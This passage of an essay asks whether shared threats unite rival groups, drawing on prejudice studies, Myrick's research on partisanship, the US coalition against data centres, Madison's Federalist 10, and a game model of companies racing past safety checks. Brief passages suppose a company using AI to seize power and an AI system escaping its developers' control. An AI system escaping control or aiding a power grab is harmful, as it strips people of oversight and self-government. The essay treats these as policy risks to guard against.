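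Telling people that automation is the real danger to their jobs doesn't seem to help immigrants either. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, tried this in three studies and found no change in people's views on immigration or trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

The difference between the two sets of experiments probably lies in what participants had to do. The people planning the layoffs had to decide who would bear the losses, and many chose outsiders, whereas rating a robot as a son-in-law didn't involve taking anything from anybody. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of their own evidence that points the other way. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. The researchers think people who don't realise a machine has replaced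 them may blame foreigners instead.

None of these studies measured hostility between camps over AI. In real life, people can also blame more groups than the participants could, including those who own robots or use image generators. An illustrator who has lost her commissions could blame immigrants, but she could also blame a friend who makes his party invitations with AI.

### Foreign threats and American parties

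In 2021, the political scientist Rachel Myrick examined whether foreign threats bring Democrats and Republicans together. She first collected congressional speeches from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some time caused a security crisis for the United States. She then trained software to guess each speaker's party from the words, and treated debate as more partisan when the software guessed correctly more often. In earlier crises, mainly a few before 1940, debate about the country concerned tended to be slightly less partisan than usual. Recent crises have not had this effect, and if anything the parties have moved further apart.

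Myrick then used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to compare how the two parties' voters rated the president. The gap between their ratings narrowed by about a fifth of a standard deviation during a crisis, but half of this effect had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later. Americans did unite after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but within two years the gap was wider than it had ever been.

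Myrick also ran an experiment with 2,500 adults in June 2019. Most of them read a report on the threat from China that was attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Among people who thought it came from experts, the gap between the parties over how threatening China was was about a third as large as among people who read nothing. Among those who thought it came from the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as among people who read nothing, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats didn't.

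Other researchers ran a similar experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version of the report attributed to President Biden. Every version raised support for tougher policies on China in both parties, even when it was attributed to the other party's president. The researchers think this happened because the two parties largely agreed by then that China was a threat.

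Neither experiment significantly reduced dislike of the other party. A threat that people agree on can therefore help them agree on what to do without making them like each other. Such agreement may be enough to prevent domination, since people can resist together despite their dislike, but it does less to prevent conflict between the camps.

People may also respond differently to an invasion than to reading a report. Myrick notes that small countries with hostile neighbours may unite more readily than the United States. In Ukraine, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in President Zelensky rose from 37% in February 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion, to 90% that May.

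The table compares five of these cases.

| Threat | Did the groups agree on it? | Could one group be made to pay for it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken truck at Robbers Cave | Yes | No | More friendships between groups |
| Robots as possible colleagues or relatives | Not tested | No | Slightly less prejudice in most studies |
| Layoffs caused by new technology | Yes, by assumption | Yes, immigrants | More of the layoffs fell on immigrants |
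| China, in a report from Trump, 2019 | No | No | The parties' views moved apart |
| China, in reports from either party, 2023 | Mostly | No | Both parties favoured tougher policies, but their hostility didn't fall |

A threat seems to bring groups together when they agree that it is real and neither can shift the burden to the other. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five cases, which involve very different kinds of groups.

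### The coalition against data centres

Opposition to data centres in the United States meets both conditions fairly well. Residents of both parties fear higher bills, noise and the loss of water, and they can blame an outside developer. The issue has put Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, on the same side as Steve Bannon, the nationalist who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025. Two months earlier, Bannon had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Both describe AI as a project that enriches a few technology billionaires at the expense of workers, though they disagree about immigration and much else.

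Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts the groups and the projects they oppose. Its first report, summarised in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years. The 2025 figures come from coverage of its later work in Fortune (2026) and in The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The latest figures are in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

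| Period | Opposition groups | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | 142 in 24 states | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | 396 at the end of the year | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 in 49 states | $130 billion |

The growth is impressive, but the dollar figures exaggerate what the opponents have achieved because they mostly count delays. In the first report, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, notes that Data Center Watch compiled that report partly with language models, and that several large projects on its list had no local opposition. Many projects would also be late without protests. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that developers may deliver 30% to 50% of the capacity due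 in 2026 late, partly because of electricity shortages.

The totals also depend heavily on a few huge projects. Data Center Watch valued the projects blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, more than 60% of its total for that year. Another record in the first quarter of 2026 is not enough to show what Data Center Watch calls a "structural shift".

The coalition has moved beyond local fights, mainly into state politics. According to Data Center Watch, legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in a total of 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first.

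A broader alliance had already won a fight over AI in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Bannon and many Democrats had campaigned against it. But it is easier to agree on stopping something than on what to do instead. Sanders might want the public to own a share of AI companies, while Bannon's audience might prefer to break them up. The coalition's clearest successes so far have been stopping or delaying particular measures and projects.

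Its local victories can also push a project elsewhere instead of stopping it. Exponent found that some of the cancelled projects had reappeared as similar proposals nearby. The developer doesn't have to bribe or deceive anyone, only to find a place where people are less organised or need the tax revenue more. A statewide moratorium would prevent this within one state, but the developer could still move to another state.

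### Madison's argument for many factions

James Madison, who later became president, argued in 1787 that division could protect people. His argument appeared in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, essays that urged Americans to adopt their new constitution.

Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the common good. He thought a government could get rid of factions only by destroying liberty, which would be worse than having factions, or by giving everybody the same opinions, which was impossible. He therefore looked for a way to limit the harm factions do.

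Madison argued that the main danger from faction in a republic is a majority that wants to oppress the rest, since a minority can be outvoted. In a small republic with only two or three interests, one interest may well have a majority. In a large republic with many interests, a majority is less likely to share a wish to oppress anyone, and if it does, its members will find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison".

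The same difficulty helps a kleptocrat stay in power. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that October, Madison called divide and rule "the reprobated axiom of tyranny", but added that, with some qualifications, it was the only way to run a republic justly.

The obstacle also affects good majorities. Most voters in both American parties want stricter rules for AI companies, and a system designed to make it hard for majorities to act may frustrate them. Madison also underestimated the danger from minorities. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake often organises more easily than a large one whose members each have little at stake. A dozen AI companies can agree to pay for lobbyists, while each of their hundred million customers would gain only a little from opposing them and would rather leave the work to somebody else.

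### Rivals and critics

Madison's argument has a counterpart in debates about who should build advanced AI. One proposal is to merge the leading Western companies' efforts into a single project, so that they stop racing each other. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue tentatively against this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), largely because it would concentrate power. If one of several companies with similarly capable systems tries to use its system to seize power, the others may be able to detect and resist the attempt, but the head of a single project would have no such rivals.

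How well division protects people depends on what the rivals want. Companies that compete for customers may still cooperate to defeat a law that would cost them all money. Their rivalry protects the public most when it gives one company a reason to expose another, as when it can win customers by showing that a competitor's system is unsafe.

Disagreement also helps people notice mistakes. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length, after several people working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer instead, participants agreed with the majority only about a quarter as often. They also made far fewer mistakes when that helper gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's. So a critic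 of AI who is wrong about extinction might still make it easier for an engineer to mention a fault in the system she is testing.

Companies can lose this benefit by silencing critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that employees who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the requirement after the report. Until then, outsiders could not know how many former employees had kept quiet because of it.

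Appeals to unity against an enemy can suppress dissent across a whole country. In 1918 the American socialist Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech against the First World War. In the dispute over data centres, Kevin O'Leary has already accused his critics of working for China, though nobody has gone to prison for opposing the centres. If more Americans come to see AI as a contest with China, researchers who want to slow its development could face similar accusations.

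A movement against AI could also treat its critics as traitors. Park and Tegmark call people who expect to gain from AI "collaborationist", a word that recalls those who helped the Nazis in occupied Europe. If restrictors dismissed a doctor as a collaborator because she thinks an AI system saves her patients' lives, they would not find out whether she was right. Myrick raises a related worry that government leaders who believe threats unite people have a reason to exaggerate them, or even to provoke a crisis.

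### When rivals race

Rivals can also put everybody in danger by racing each other. Suppose two companies are competing to build a system worth 10 to whichever finishes first. Safety checks take time, so if only one company skips them, it is certain to win. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. But a system that hasn't passed the checks has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing.

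If both companies do the checks, each can expect 5. If only one does them, the company that skips them can get 7 and the other gets nothing. If both skip them, each gets 3.5. Each company therefore does better by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and end up with 3.5 instead of 5.

The result changes if the companies are less hostile and each values the other's victory at 6, because it trusts the other to share the benefits. If both do the checks, each can expect 8. Skipping them alone would yield only 7, so neither wants to skip first. But each would still skip the checks if it expected the other to, because both skipping is worth 5.6 to each, while doing the checks alone is worth 4.2. The race is now a stag hunt, and inspections that reassured each company about the other could keep both careful.

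Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found something similar in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which uses a more general model in which teams choose how careful to be. More teams can increase the danger, and so can more enmity between them. This complicates the case for rival centres of power, because each additional rival makes it harder for any one of them to take over but may make an accident more likely. Reducing hostility between rivals avoids this trade-off, because it makes the race safer without giving anyone a monopoly.

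### What makes division protective

Having many groups helps only if they decide independently. Suppose a company wants a law that would give it control of all the AI in a country, and the law needs a majority to pass. If one camp has 55% of the votes and a 20% chance of supporting the law, the law has a 20% chance of passing. If there are instead ten equal groups, each with an independent 20% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least six do so is 0.6%.

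Good laws can still pass under this arrangement. If each group has an 80% chance of supporting a sensible safety rule, the rule has a 97% chance of passing with ten groups, compared with 80% when one camp decides. But if all ten groups got their news from the same chatbot, its owner could mislead them all at once, and they would offer no more protection than a single camp.

Overlap between the groups also matters. A Republican farmer and a Democratic teacher who oppose the same data centre have a reason to stay on speaking terms when they quarrel about abortion. If everyone who opposed data centres were a Democrat, and every Democrat also belonged to the same churches and read the same news, ten groups would behave like two camps. Americans still have the advantage of overlap on AI, because their views cut across party, age and education.

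The groups also need shared rules. The calculation above assumes that if six groups agree, they can pass a law and the other four will obey it. Without elections and courts that people trust, each group might have to resist the company alone. Peoples with no central ruler, like the Mapuche, sometimes held out against an invader for centuries, but they had territory and weapons. A group of illustrators has neither, and depends on a judge who is willing to rule against the company.

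Finally, groups that disagree about most things must be able to act together on the few interests they share. They can do this without merging, by cooperating on a particular lawsuit or bill and then going back to disagreeing. Park and Tegmark's own model allows for this, since a movement with several parts can sometimes survive a defeat that would end a united one.

Enemies cooperated against a common threat even at the height of the Cold War. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and experts, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1966. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The two governments agreed that smallpox was dangerous, and neither had created it. Cooperating against an AI system that escaped its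 developers' control would be harder, because a company in one country would have built it and the other country would know whom to blame.
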